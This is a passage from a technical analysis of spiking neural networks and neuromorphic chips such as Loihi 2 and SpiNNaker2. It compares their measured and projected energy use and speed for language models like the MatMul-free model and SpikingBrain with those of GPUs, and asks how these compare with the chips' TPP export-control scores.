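where s is the fraction of neurons that spike in a timestep, k is the energy of a MAC divided by that of an addition, and d is the fraction of the conventional network's activations that are not zero. The left side is the number of spikes per connection. With k = 5 and a conventional chip that processes every zero, the spiking network could afford five spikes per connection. If the conventional chip skips zeros and 80% of its activations are zero, the limit falls to one.

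Moving data lowers it further. Yan and colleagues put an addition at 0.054 picojoules and sending one spike to a neighbouring core at 3 picojoules, about 55 times as much. The second figure is based on the first Loihi chip and includes the overhead of addressing and routing each packet. For neurons with 4,096 inputs, the break-even points are:

| Timesteps | Weight length | Highest spike rate at which spiking saves energy | Spikes per connection |
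|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 bits | 29.7% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 8 bits | 8.2% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4 bits | 5.7% | 0.29 |

Changing the energy of data movement by 50% in either direction shifts the limit for five timesteps to between 3.4% and 10.8%. Changing the energy of additions or MACs by the same percentage shifts it by at most 0.05 percentage points. In this model, the low energy of additions hardly matters, and the outcome depends almost entirely on how many spikes the chip has to send and how much energy each one takes.

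Yan and colleagues then measured spike rates in VGG16 networks with three to eight timesteps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, twelve cases in all, and varied the cost of sending a bit as a spike:

| Cost per bit, compared with sending dense data | Spiking energy as a share of conventional | Cases in which spiking uses less |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 59–87% | 12 of 12 |
| 4 times | 54–102% | 11 of 12 |
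| 12 times (based on the first Loihi) | 99–227% | 1 of 12 |
| 64 times | 132–228% | 0 of 12 |

At 12 times the energy per bit, time-to-first-spike coding uses less energy than the conventional network in seven of the twelve cases instead of one, and the largest saving is 34%. These networks distinguish only four to nine values per activation. An 8-bit version would need 255 timesteps, and the model counts the energy of reading and writing every neuron's potential at each of them.

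Graded spikes avoid the extra timesteps that binary spikes need. *All in one timestep* (2025) reports that memory accesses take about a thousand times as much energy as synaptic operations. Compared with a conventional network, memory accesses used about 20% more energy with binary spikes over eight timesteps, but 56% less with eight-level graded spikes in a single timestep. Each graded operation takes more energy, but the network needs far fewer memory accesses.

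*An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency* (Lemaire, Novac and colleagues, 2022) estimated that its spiking networks were six to eight times as efficient as conventional ones. But *Efficiency analysis of Artificial vs Spiking Neural Networks on FPGAs*, which Lemaire co-wrote, measured both kinds of network on programmable chips and found the spiking ones clearly less efficient in general. The measurements deserve more weight than the estimate, although they also reflect the idle power and limited parallelism of those particular designs.

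*Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications* (2026) simulates two specialized accelerators with the same basic pipeline, one for each kind of network. The spiking version uses 2.6 to 2.7 times less energy with 16 timesteps and 4.3 to 4.5 times less with four. Yan and colleagues name the spiking accelerator, LoAS, as one that reduces the energy needed to move spikes, which probably explains part of the difference. But even when data transfer takes equal energy in both kinds of network, their model gives rate-coded networks an advantage of at most 1.7 times.

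Kranzlmüller and colleagues compare networks of equal theoretical capacity instead of equal precision, and conclude that conventional networks are more efficient only under specific conditions. Their model favors spiking networks by assuming that the conventional chip processes every zero. It also relies on upper bounds on capacity, and in their experiments the number of regions grew much faster with width in conventional networks than in spiking ones.

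*To Spike or Not To Spike* concludes that conventional networks currently process static data more efficiently, but that spiking networks may be better suited to data from event cameras and similar sensors. Like Dampfhoffer and colleagues, it recommends hybrid designs that use spikes in the least active layers and conventional processing elsewhere.

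## Which language models have run on spiking chips?

The largest language model with published measurements on a spiking chip has 370 million parameters (trained numbers, mostly weights). It ran on 24 Loihi 2 chips in 2025, and its neurons sent each other 16-bit numbers rather than one-bit spikes. A much smaller model ran on a single SpiNNaker2 chip in 2023. Both models used less energy than a GPU handling one input at a time, but neither did more useful work per chip than one would expect from the chip's TPP. The most impressive published figures, including a 37-fold speed advantage over a small GPU, are projections for a sparser model that nobody has yet run on the hardware.

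### A small language model on SpiNNaker2

In *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023), Nazeer, Schöne and colleagues present what they call the first language model on a neuromorphic device. The model is a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, called the state, in its units. Much like a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a unit sends its value to the others only if that value has reached a learned threshold, and then subtracts the threshold from its state. The message is a graded spike because it carries the unit's value.

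The network's three layers would have about 24 million connections, but the team used a version with only 5% of them so that it would fit in the memory of 150 cores. To take full advantage of the network's sparsity, they left the chip's MAC arrays unused and did all the arithmetic in 32-bit floating point on the Arm cores. Those cores account for only about 3 of the chip's TPP of 50.

| | SpiNNaker2 | NVIDIA A100 |
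|---|---|---|
| Time | 170 ms | 19.9 ms |
| Power | 0.39 W | 60 W |
| Energy | 0.065 J | 1.19 J |
| Perplexity | 81.4 | 81.4 |

Perplexity measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next word. A perplexity of 81.4 is equivalent to choosing among about 81 equally likely words. This matches the perplexity of the recurrent networks common before today's large language models.

SpiNNaker2 used one-eighteenth as much energy as the GPU to run the language model but took almost nine times as long. The energy advantage depends on giving the GPU one input at a time. In a second test, on hand gestures, the GPU used three times as much energy per input as SpiNNaker2 when it processed inputs one at a time, but half as much as SpiNNaker2 when it processed six together. Nazeer and colleagues could not repeat this comparison with the language model because SpiNNaker2 had no memory left for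 a second input.

Nobody appears to have published results for a complete transformer, the design behind most large language models, on SpiNNaker2. Scholze and colleagues tested only individual layers of one transformer, OPT. Fully connected layers with a single list of inputs, which fills one of the array's four rows, kept just 16 to 19% of the MAC units busy. A model that writes text for one user consists mostly of such layers. *An End-to-End DNN Inference Framework for the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic MPSoC* (2025) extends the chip's software from single layers to whole networks, with transformers as a goal, but tests it on a dummy model.

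### Removing matrix multiplication

A transformer relies on attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones. Attention is a poor fit for a chip like Loihi 2 because it multiplies activations by other activations instead of by fixed weights, and because the memory it needs grows with the length of the text.

*Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with no conventional matrix multiplications (MatMuls). It replaces both attention and ordinary weights. Every weight in its large layers is −1, 0 or +1, so a neuron with inputs 5, −3 and 2 and weights +1, 0 and −1 only has to compute 5 − 2 = 3. On a GPU, the model rounds the inputs to these layers to 8 bits.

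The team first tried to keep attention and make its activations ternary too, but training failed to converge. They turned instead to a simplified gated recurrent unit, which updates each number h in its state once per token:

h(t) = f(t) × h(t−1) + (1 − f(t)) × c(t)

Here c is a new value that the model computes from the current token, and f, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old state to keep. If h was 0.5, c is 1 and f is 0.9, the new state is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. The formula resembles the leaky neuron's, except that the model computes a new leak for each token. The state stays the same size however long the text is, so the thousandth token takes no more computation than the first.

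These updates still involve multiplication, but only element by element. In the 370-million-parameter version, each block has a state of 1,024 numbers and about 12 × 1,024² = 12.6 million ternary connections. The remaining multiplications number in the thousands.

Zhu and colleagues trained models of three sizes and compared them with transformers trained on the same amount of text. The table gives average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests, on which random guessing would score about 33%.

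| Parameters | Transformer | MatMul-free |
|---|---|---|
| 370 million | 41.1% | 40.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 48.0% | 46.2% |
| 2.7 billion | 50.7% | 49.9% |

The MatMul-free models perform slightly worse than transformers at every size. Zhu and colleagues report that the gap narrows as the models grow, and they predict from the training curves that their design would overtake the transformer at about 10²³ training operations. But the accuracy gap doesn't narrow steadily, as it is largest at the middle size, and the prediction is extrapolated from the curves of three fairly small models.

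### Fitting the model onto Loihi 2

The model suits Loihi 2 because a core can keep a neuron's state in its own memory and update it there, which is all the recurrent unit requires. The chip can also skip connections with a weight of zero, which make up about 35% of all connections in the 370-million-parameter model. One block fits on one chip because its 12.6 million weights, at 8 bits each, would take up most of the roughly 15 megabytes that 120 cores have for connections.

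Abreu, Zhu and colleagues describe the deployment in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. They had to convert the whole model to integers because the chip has no floating-point arithmetic. Small lookup tables replace functions that integers cannot express, such as the smooth curve that produces f. Before each ternary layer, the model divides the activations by a measure of their overall size. Because a Loihi 2 neuron can access only its own state, an extra neuron collects the whole layer's values to calculate this measure.

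That step reduced accuracy when the model used 8-bit activations. In a GPU simulation of the chip's arithmetic, average accuracy with 8-bit activations fell by 10.7% relative to the original model, but it did not fall with 16-bit activations, so Abreu and colleagues used 16 bits on the chip. They found that the chip's output closely matched the simulation, but the accuracy scores come from the GPU.

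The messages between neurons are therefore graded spikes, and most neurons send one for every token. Even in the 8-bit version, which rounds more activations to zero, only about 10% of the MACs in the blocks have a zero activation. One-bit spikes and sparse activity, which distinguish spiking networks, contribute almost nothing to the results. The model benefits mainly from having its weights and states stored beside the arithmetic units.

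### What Abreu and colleagues measured

A language model first processes the prompt and then generates new text. During prompt processing, all the text already exists, so a token can enter the first chip while earlier tokens are still passing through the others. During generation, each token depends on the one before it, so each token must pass through all 24 blocks before the next can start, and only one of the 24 chips is working at any moment.

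Abreu and colleagues first ran one block on one chip and used the results to estimate the full model's speed and energy use. They then ran all 24 blocks on 24 chips, timed the steps and measured the power. Zhu and colleagues give a third set of figures in a later version of their paper. They started from the single-chip estimate and assumed that communication between chips slows the model by about 20%.

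| Basis | Generation (tokens per second) | Energy per token (mJ) | Prompt processing (tokens per second) | Energy per token (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 chips, measured | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| Estimate from one chip | 71.3 | 59 | 13,965 | 2.8 |
| Estimate with 20% slowdown | 59.4 | 70.8 | 11,637 | 3.4 |

The measured system was 1.7 times slower than the single-chip estimate when generating text and 2.1 times slower when processing prompts. Generation also used almost seven times as much energy per token as estimated. Abreu and colleagues expected further optimization to bring energy use close to the estimate, but had not shown this.

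Zhu and colleagues report at least four times the throughput and a tenth of the energy use of an edge GPU (one for small devices) when generating text, based on the estimate with the 20% slowdown. The measurements support a little under three times the throughput and about half the energy use. Later papers, including *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026), repeat the larger figures.

The measured system lacked the layer that turns a token into 1,024 numbers and the layer that turns the final 1,024 numbers into a choice among 32,000 tokens, so the measured rates cover only the 24 blocks between them. In preliminary tests, the output layer needed another seven chips. Abreu and colleagues expect the two layers to increase power use but have little effect on speed.

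### Comparison with an almost idle GPU

Abreu and colleagues compare the 24 chips with an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, the edge GPU, and an H100, a data-centre GPU whose fastest version has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H200. Each system processed one text at a time. The generation figures are for texts of 500 tokens.

| Hardware and model | Generation (tokens per second) | Energy per token (mJ) | 500-token prompt (tokens per second) | 16,000-token prompt (tokens per second) |
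|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Loihi 2 chips, MatMul-free | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 6,632 |
| H100, MatMul-free | 13.4 | 10,100 | 11,400 | 84,600 |
| H100, transformer of the same size | 22.4 | 5,500 | 21,600 | 60,500 |
| Jetson, Qwen2 (500 million parameters) | 13.4 | 791 | 627 | 3,617 |

When generating text, the Loihi 2 system was about three times as fast as an H100 running the same model and used 25 times less energy. But the H100's 13 or 22 tokens per second is far below what it can do. The model's 16-bit weights take up about 0.74 gigabytes, and even the slowest version of the H100 can read 2,000 gigabytes per second from memory, enough to read all the weights about 2,700 times per second. Neither arithmetic nor memory speed explains the low rate, which is probably caused by the software overhead of starting many tiny calculations one after another.

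Prompt processing makes better use of the GPU, and the MAC counts show how much. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, by Richter, Lin and colleagues, puts the model at 307 million MACs per token, or 12.8 million for each of the 24 chips. At 6,632 tokens per second, each chip delivers

- 12.8 million × 6,632 = 0.085 trillion MACs per second

The highest SynOp rate Intel gives for Hala Point works out to 0.33 trillion per second per chip. The table shows the same calculation for the H100 with an 8,000-token prompt.

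| | 24 Loihi 2 chips | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 6,632 | 51,600 |
| MACs delivered (trillion per second) | 2.0 | 15.8 |
| Peak MACs (trillion per second) | 7.9 | 495 |
| Share of peak | 26% | 3.2% |

The H100 used from 0.7% of its peak rate with a 500-token prompt to 5.3% with 16,000 tokens. Its peak is about 60 times that of the 24 Loihi 2 chips, but at 8,000 tokens it was only eight times as fast, because the share of its peak that it used was an eighth of theirs. A small model and a single text gave the GPU too little work, so these results alone don't show that peak rates greatly understate Loihi 2's performance.

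Larger models and many simultaneous users make much fuller use of a GPU. If the H100 reached 40% of its peak on this model, it would process about 645,000 tokens per second, nearly 100 times as many as the Loihi 2 system. Even at a much lower speed, with a 16,000-token prompt, it used 0.9 millijoules per token, a quarter of what the Loihi 2 chips used.

The Loihi 2 system could also generate more tokens per second in total by serving several users at once. During generation, each chip is idle while 23 of the 24 blocks run, so it could in principle process tokens from other texts in that time. The system's prompt-processing speed, measured with every chip busy, suggests a ceiling of about 6,600 tokens per second across all users. Abreu and colleagues tested only one text at a time.

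The GPU's low utilisation is a disadvantage in a device that serves one user, as a phone or robot might. With a 500-token prompt, the Loihi 2 system would produce its first token after 99 milliseconds, compared with 659 for a model of similar size on the Jetson. However, the models differ in quality. Qwen2 averages 51.1% on the six multiple-choice tests, while the MatMul-free model averages 39.6%, about six points above guessing. Abreu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to Qwen2's training and expect that better training would help their model too.

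### Silencing neurons with a learned threshold

Nearly all of the model's neurons send a message for every token, so Loihi 2 can skip little work. In August 2026, Richter and colleagues published a way to train the model so that most of its neurons stay silent.

They add a gate in front of every large layer. The gate sets an activation x to zero if its size is below a threshold Δ, and otherwise moves it towards zero by Δ:

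x′ = sign(x) × max(|x| − Δ, 0)

With a threshold of 0.3, an activation of 0.2 becomes 0, −0.5 becomes −0.2, and 2.0 becomes 1.7. Large activations of either sign stay nonzero, which matters because language models depend on a few unusually large values. A core can apply the gate to each activation separately. Keeping a fixed number of the largest activations instead would require all the cores that share a layer to compare values before any could start.

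Richter and colleagues trained the finished models on another 4 billion tokens of text. This training set a separate threshold for each layer. A penalty pushed activations toward zero, more strongly in layers where a zero saves more MACs. Counting zeros directly would not show which way to adjust an activation, so the penalty used a smooth substitute that rises from nearly 0 to 1 as an activation approaches zero.

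Applying the gate everywhere makes a large difference. Earlier methods replaced the smooth function inside part of each block with a ReLU. In the 370-million-parameter model, that silenced 88% of the inputs to one large layer but saved only 22% of all MACs, because most other layers remained dense. The new method saves two to four times as many:

| Model | MACs saved | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
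|---|---|---|---|
| 370 million, weaker penalty | 64.3% | 41.9% | 41.2% |
| 370 million, stronger penalty | 76.2% | 41.9% | 39.7% |
| 2.7 billion, weaker penalty | 61.5% | 50.6% | 48.5% |

The accuracies are averages over four tests, on which guessing would score about 31%. With the stronger penalty, the smaller model lost 2.1 points, which is a fifth of its lead over guessing and so a more significant loss than it appears from the raw scores. With the weaker penalty, the larger model saved slightly less than the smaller one and lost three times as many points. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign here that larger models are easier to make sparse.

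The savings are relative to a network with no zeros, and are smaller relative to the original models, which already have some. For the smaller model with the stronger penalty, Richter and colleagues list a drop from 307 million to 95 million MACs per token, a saving of 69%. For the larger model, the count falls from 2.32 billion to 1.01 billion, a saving of 56%.

### Projected speed of the sparse model

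Richter and colleagues did not run the sparse model on Loihi 2. They took the speeds that Abreu and colleagues had measured for the dense model and multiplied them by two factors:

sparse speed = dense speed × 1/r × 1/(0.8 + 0.2 × ρ)

Here r is the effective MAC density, and ρ is the share of messages between chips that the sparse model still has to send. The second factor assumes that communication takes 20% of the time. In generation, blocks run one after another, so r is the average density, 0.20. In prompt processing, the slowest block delays the others, so r is the highest density, 0.31.

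| | Dense, measured | Sparse, projected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 41.5 tokens per second | 224 tokens per second | 5.4 times |
| Prompt processing | 6,632 tokens per second | 23,200 tokens per second | 3.5 times |

Richter and colleagues also assume that power stays constant, so the energy per token falls by the same factors, to 75 and 1.1 millijoules.

The projection for generation is probably too high, because it assumes that cutting MACs by 80% cuts the calculation time by 80%. At Loihi 2's highest SynOp rate, the 307 million MACs for one token would take less than a millisecond, but the measured system needed 24 milliseconds. The MACs must take longer than that in practice, because one layer occupies only some of a chip's cores. But much of the time may be spent synchronizing cores, calculating the overall size of the activations and passing results along, and silent neurons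 would speed up these steps less. If MACs took half of the time, removing 80% of them would raise the speed to about 69 tokens per second instead of the projected 224.

Numerical precision also makes the projection uncertain. The projection starts from the speed of a dense system that used 16-bit activations, because 8-bit ones lost too much accuracy in the chip's arithmetic. The sparse model has 8-bit activations, and someone would have to test whether it tolerates that arithmetic any better.

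The headline 37-fold gain compares a projected 23,200 tokens per second with 627 for Qwen2 on a Jetson when processing a 500-token prompt. The measured dense system was 10.6 times as fast as the Jetson on this test, and the projection accounts for the remaining factor of 3.5. With an 8,000-token prompt, which makes better use of the Jetson, the projected gain falls to sixfold. For text generation, it is about 16-fold.

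Richter and colleagues call the MatMul-free model the only billion-parameter language model deployed on neuromorphic hardware. The model has versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, but the hardware measurements are for the 370-million-parameter version. A block of the 2.7-billion-parameter version has six times as many weights as the blocks that Abreu and colleagues ran, so it would not fit on one Loihi 2 chip at 8 bits per weight. When Intel announced Hala Point in 2024, it described neuromorphic large language models as a future prospect.

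Even if the projection is right, it doesn't suggest that Loihi 2's TPP is too low. At 23,200 tokens per second, each chip would do the work of 0.30 trillion dense MACs per second. That is slightly below 0.33 trillion, the peak rate used in the export formula to calculate its TPP of about 5. Skipping zeros would only make up for the time that the chip now loses to other tasks.

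## Can large spiking models be trained without conventional accelerators?

Nobody appears to have trained a large spiking model without conventional accelerators so far. The largest language models that their developers describe as spiking, with up to 76 billion parameters, began as ordinary transformers. The developers adapted them on GPUs and added the spikes after nearly all the training was over. Networks trained entirely on neuromorphic chips are thousands of times smaller. The low scores of spiking chips are therefore not misleading about training.

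### Surrogate gradients

A training program gives a network an example, measures the error in its output and calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. This rate of change is the weight's gradient. The program then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, starts at the output and works back through the layers.

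The method depends on outputs that change gradually, but a spike is all or nothing. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 0.5 reaches a potential of 0.4 when it should have fired. A slightly larger weight might raise the potential to 0.41, but the neuron still would not fire and the error would stay the same. The gradient is zero, so the program does not change the weight. The output changes only at the threshold, where it jumps, so the slope there is infinite.

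*The Backpropagation Algorithm Implemented on Spiking Neuromorphic Hardware* (Renner, Sheldon and colleagues, 2021) uses a common way around this, the surrogate gradient. The neuron still either fires or stays silent when the network runs, but when the program works backwards, it treats the output as if it rose in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the potential rises from 0 to 1. The slope is then 1 inside that range and 0 outside it. At a potential of 0.4 the slope is 1, so the program raises the weight, and after enough examples the neuron fires. The gradient is only approximate because it comes from a function that the neuron does not compute.

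### The cost of each timestep

A spiking neuron's potential also depends on its potential one timestep earlier, so the program has to trace a weight's contribution to an error back through the timesteps as well as the layers. This is called backpropagation through time. At each timestep, the program needs the neuron's potential, to look up the surrogate slope, and the inputs, to see which weights were in use. Renner (2022) names storing these forward activations as one reason backpropagation is hard to put on a chip. *Hand-Gesture Recognition Based on EMG and Event-Based Camera Sensor Fusion* reports that SLAYER, a training framework for Intel's Loihi, likewise tracks every neuron's membrane potential and uses it to calculate gradients.

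Training also takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the network. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the forward pass takes 1 million MACs. Passing the errors back to the inputs takes another million, and so does calculating the gradients of the weights. A GPU repeats all of this at every timestep:

| Timesteps | MACs per training example | Potentials and inputs to store |
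|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 2,000 |
| 4 | 12 million | 8,000 |
| 100 | 300 million | 200,000 |

A network of a million neurons that stores two 16-bit numbers per neuron at each timestep uses 400 megabytes per example over 100 timesteps. A batch of 64 examples would need about 26 gigabytes, compared with a quarter of a gigabyte for a single timestep.

An event-driven chip could skip some of this work, but a smaller share than when it only runs the network. If 10% of the inputs spike, the forward pass takes 100,000 additions and the weight gradients take another 100,000. The errors are ordinary numbers, and nearly every neuron may have one, so passing them back can still take a million MACs. That makes 1.2 million operations per timestep, or 40% of the dense count. At 10% density, a spiking network therefore matches the operation count of a conventional one at ten timesteps when running,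 but at only 2.5 when training. Some errors are cancelled where the surrogate slope is zero, which would reduce the total. A chip that passes errors back as ordinary numbers still needs multipliers, which TPP counts.

GPUs also get their speed from processing many steps of a sequence at once, but a spiking neuron must finish one timestep before it starts the next. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SpikingBrain2.0* that conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training, because of this sequential dependence and because single spikes carry too little precision.

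Language models trained in spiking form have therefore stayed small. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 0.5 billion tokens. Its average score on question-answering tests was 31.9%, up from 29.0% with 0.1 billion tokens. Other developers use distillation, in which a spiking model learns to imitate a trained conventional one. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) reports a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way on 25 billion tokens. *SpikingMamba* (2025) used 7 billion tokens and predicted text better than two earlier spiking models trained from scratch, even though only the earlier models had trained on the same kind of text as the test.

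### SpikingBrain

The much larger SpikingBrain models come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open transformer already trained on 18 trillion tokens. They replaced its attention with two kinds that require less computation. In one, each token attends only to the last 4,000 or so tokens, and in the other, the model compresses all the preceding text into a state of fixed size. They then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens, less than 1% of the original number.

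The 76-billion-parameter version is a mixture-of-experts model, also built from Qwen2.5-7B with about 160 billion tokens of further training. The team made 16 copies of the feed-forward part in most layers. Each token passes through one of these "experts" and one that all tokens share, so only 12 billion parameters are active for any token.

Both models were trained on hundreds of C550 GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. Pan and colleagues report that the 7B model processed 1,558 tokens per second per GPU, using 23.4% of the GPU's peak rate. With 7 billion weights, three MACs per weight per token and two operations per MAC, each GPU performed about 65 trillion operations per second. This implies a peak of around 280 trillion, which at 16 bits gives a TPP of about 4,500. That is close to the main export limit of 4,800 and more than 800 times the SynOp-based score of a Loihi 2 chip.

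Spikes played almost no part in this training. The team added them to the finished models, using 128 text samples to calibrate the conversion. For the 7B model, this took about an hour and a half on one GPU. The main benchmark results are for models that compute with ordinary floating-point numbers.

The conversion turns each activation into a spike count by dividing it by a threshold and rounding the result. The threshold is the average magnitude of the activations divided by a constant, usually 3. If the average is 0.6, the threshold is 0.2 and an activation of 1.0 becomes a count of 5. The neuron sends the count in binary, so 5 (101) takes two spikes in three time slots. For negative activations, the neuron sends spikes of −1.

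The same conversion can also run during training. A GPU then calculates the whole spike count in one step, and the backward pass ignores the rounding, a simple surrogate gradient method called straight-through estimation. This avoids computing and storing extra timesteps, but the neurons are not spiking neurons in the usual sense, because their potential does not leak and spike timing has no effect.

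Only the inputs to the large weight multiplications become spikes. The attention calculations still use ordinary numbers.

### SpikingBrain2.0 and conversion without training

SpikingBrain2.0, from April 2026, has 5 billion parameters and started from Qwen3-4B. Better data and a distillation stage cut the additional training to 14 billion tokens, which took 4,656 NVIDIA A100 GPU-hours. Adding a version that also processes images brought the total to just under 7,000 GPU-hours. Here, too, the developers converted the finished model's activations into spikes.

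*Spike-driven Large Language Model* describes a method that converts existing models, without training, into networks that exchange spikes of −1, 0 and +1. The largest model converted is Qwen2.5-14B. An optional step that makes the spikes sparser uses about 10 million tokens on eight GPUs.

The table compares the models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The last row gives the average loss on a wider set of tests when spikes replace ordinary numbers.

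| | SpikingBrain-7B | SpikingBrain-76B | SpikingBrain2.0-5B | Spike-driven Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| Further training (tokens) | 150 billion | 160 billion | 14 billion | none |
| Training hardware | MetaX C550 | MetaX C550 | NVIDIA A100 | none |
| MMLU, base model | 74.2 | 75.3 | 72.5 | – |
| MMLU, converted, without spikes | 65.8 | 73.6 | 69.0 | – |
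| Points lost to spikes | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Changing the attention lowers the 7B model's accuracy far more than adding spikes does. The model performs about as well as Llama 3.1 8B, a conventional model of similar size, but much worse than its base model. The 76B version scores slightly lower than its base model, despite having about ten times as many parameters.

Spiking models lose more accuracy on harder tasks. The reasoning version of SpikingBrain2.0 scored 33% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 47% after extra training, while the corresponding Qwen3 model scored 77%. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lack of difficult training examples. The spike-driven version of Llama 3 8B solved 19% of a set of school mathematics problems with eight timesteps and 32% with sixteen, while the original solved 49%. The spike-driven version reached 47% only with 32 timesteps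 and more precise weights.

### What the sparsity figures mean

Pan and colleagues report a sparsity of 69% for SpikingBrain-7B and 64% for SpikingBrain2.0. These figures are the percentage of time slots that are empty, and each activation spans several slots. In SpikingBrain-7B, only 18.4% of activations produce no spikes, so a chip that used graded spikes could skip only that share of the MACs. Activations produce 1.13 spikes on average.

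These models all exceed the break-even point of one spike per connection. SpikingBrain2.0 fills 36% of its seven slots per activation, or 2.5 spikes. The spike-driven Qwen2.5-14B fills 21% of eight slots, or 1.7 spikes. Each model therefore performs more additions than its dense version performs MACs, so any advantage has to come from each addition using fewer resources than a MAC.

*Spike-driven Large Language Model* nevertheless reports a ninefold drop in operations for Llama 2 7B, from 6.91 trillion to 0.75 trillion. The lower figure matches a count in which each operation on short numbers counts as one-sixteenth of a full operation. If each counted as one, the total would be about 12 trillion. Doubling the timesteps from eight to sixteen doubles the computation and raises the average test score from 66.4% to 68.8%.

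### The 100-fold speedup

The most widely repeated claim about SpikingBrain is that it is over 100 times as fast as a conventional model, Qwen2.5. The figure refers to the time before the first word of an answer appears when the prompt is 4 million tokens long, roughly the length of several dozen novels. The team could not test Qwen2.5 at that length, so it extrapolated from shorter prompts. The comparison ran on NVIDIA H100 GPUs. At 1 million tokens, the longest prompt both models processed, SpikingBrain-7B took 1.05 seconds on 32 GPUs and Qwen2.5 took 27.9 seconds, a factor of 26.5.

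That extrapolation is reasonable, because ordinary attention needs four times as much computation when the prompt doubles in length. But the speedup comes from the new attention, not from the spikes. Pan and colleagues tested the components separately on a smaller model with a prompt of 128,000 tokens. Changing the attention cut the waiting time from 12.6 to 4.7 seconds. Spike coding left it at 4.7 seconds, because a GPU processes the spike counts as ordinary integers.

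The advantage also disappears with shorter texts. On a single MetaX GPU, SpikingBrain-7B took 16.0 seconds to process a prompt of 128,000 tokens and generate a short answer, compared with 38.5 seconds for Qwen2.5. At 32,000 tokens, it was slightly slower than Qwen2.5, at 8.5 seconds compared with 8.0. Mixed attention, which requires less computation, is also less reliable at retrieving details. In tests on the smaller model, the version with full attention retrieved a fact hidden in a text of about 8,000 tokens 98% of the time, compared with 44% for the version with mixed attention.

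For SpikingBrain2.0, the corresponding figure is tenfold at 4 million tokens, and this time the team measured both models, using 32 H100s. The attention is again responsible. On eight A100s with a 128,000-token prompt, however, SpikingBrain2.0 took 9.0 milliseconds to produce each further token, compared with 6.3 for Qwen3-4B.

None of these models ran on a spiking chip in the published tests. The first SpikingBrain ran on GPUs, and a 1-billion-parameter version ran on an ordinary Intel desktop processor. For SpikingBrain2.0, the team designed a circuit that adds weights in response to spikes and simulated it in a 28-nanometre process. It took up 71% less area than a circuit with 8-bit multipliers and drew 47% less power at 500 MHz. However, the spiking circuit receives each activation's bits one at a time. If both circuits accept the same number of inputs per clock cycle, the spiking one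 needs seven cycles for a multiplication that the other does in one, and it would use almost four times the energy.

### Learning on the chip

Training on a neuromorphic chip means adapting backpropagation to hardware in which each core can use only the information that reaches it. Renner and colleagues list several obstacles. Connections carry signals in one direction, so the errors need a second set of connections with the same weights, and the two sets must stay equal as the weights change. The chip must also store the forward activity until the errors arrive. *Adaptive Extreme Edge Computing for Wearable Devices* adds that no weight can change until the data have passed through the whole network and the errors have come back, which is a poor fit for hardware with many independent cores.

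Renner and colleagues nevertheless implemented the whole procedure on the first Loihi chip, in work published in *Nature Communications* in 2024. A ring of 12 neurons passes a single spike around and acts as a clock. At each step it brings certain layers close to their threshold, so that only those layers can respond. The activity and the matching error therefore reach the two ends of a connection together, and the chip's built-in learning rule changes the weight. Errors also travel as spikes, with positive and negative errors in separate phases, which avoids multiplying by them. The neurons keep no memory between timesteps, so the chip performs backpropagation but not backpropagation through time.

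The network has three layers and recognizes handwritten digits from MNIST, a beginner's benchmark. It got 95.7% right after 60 passes through the training data. It used 81 of Loihi's 128 cores, and learning from one image took 1.48 milliseconds, almost nine times as long as classifying one. The input layer has about 400 neurons. With a hidden layer of 1,000, for example, such a network would have 410,000 weights. A 7-billion-parameter language model has about 17,000 times as many.

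*Event-Based Backpropagation on the Neuromorphic Platform SpiNNaker2* (Béna et al., 2024) reports training networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons on the chip with an algorithm called EventProp. EventProp calculates exact gradients instead of surrogate ones, and it addresses the dense backward pass by sending errors between neurons only as occasional packets. The demonstration used the Yin Yang dataset, which is far easier than MNIST and requires a network to tell which part of a yin-yang symbol a point lies in.

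Local learning rules avoid the backward pass. On the first Loihi, a connection can update its own weight using a formula of additions and multiplications, as *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems* describes. The best-known local rule that approximates backpropagation is e-prop. Each connection keeps a running trace of how its recent activity has affected the receiving neuron, and a learning signal then turns the trace into a weight change. E-prop's memory use does not grow with the number of timesteps, but its gradient omits some of the indirect effects that neurons have on each other. Researchers have run e-prop on the first SpiNNaker and on a prototype of SpiNNaker2 in programmable logic, according to Béna and colleagues. Others run the network on a neuromorphic chip and calculate the gradients on an ordinary computer.

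### How far the chips are from a language model

Even with better algorithms, there would still be a shortage of memory. Pan and colleagues trained SpikingBrain2.0 with AdamW, a standard method that keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes per value, the weights, gradients and averages of a 5-billion-parameter model take up 80 gigabytes, not counting activations. Hala Point's 1,152 chips have about 29 gigabytes of memory in total.

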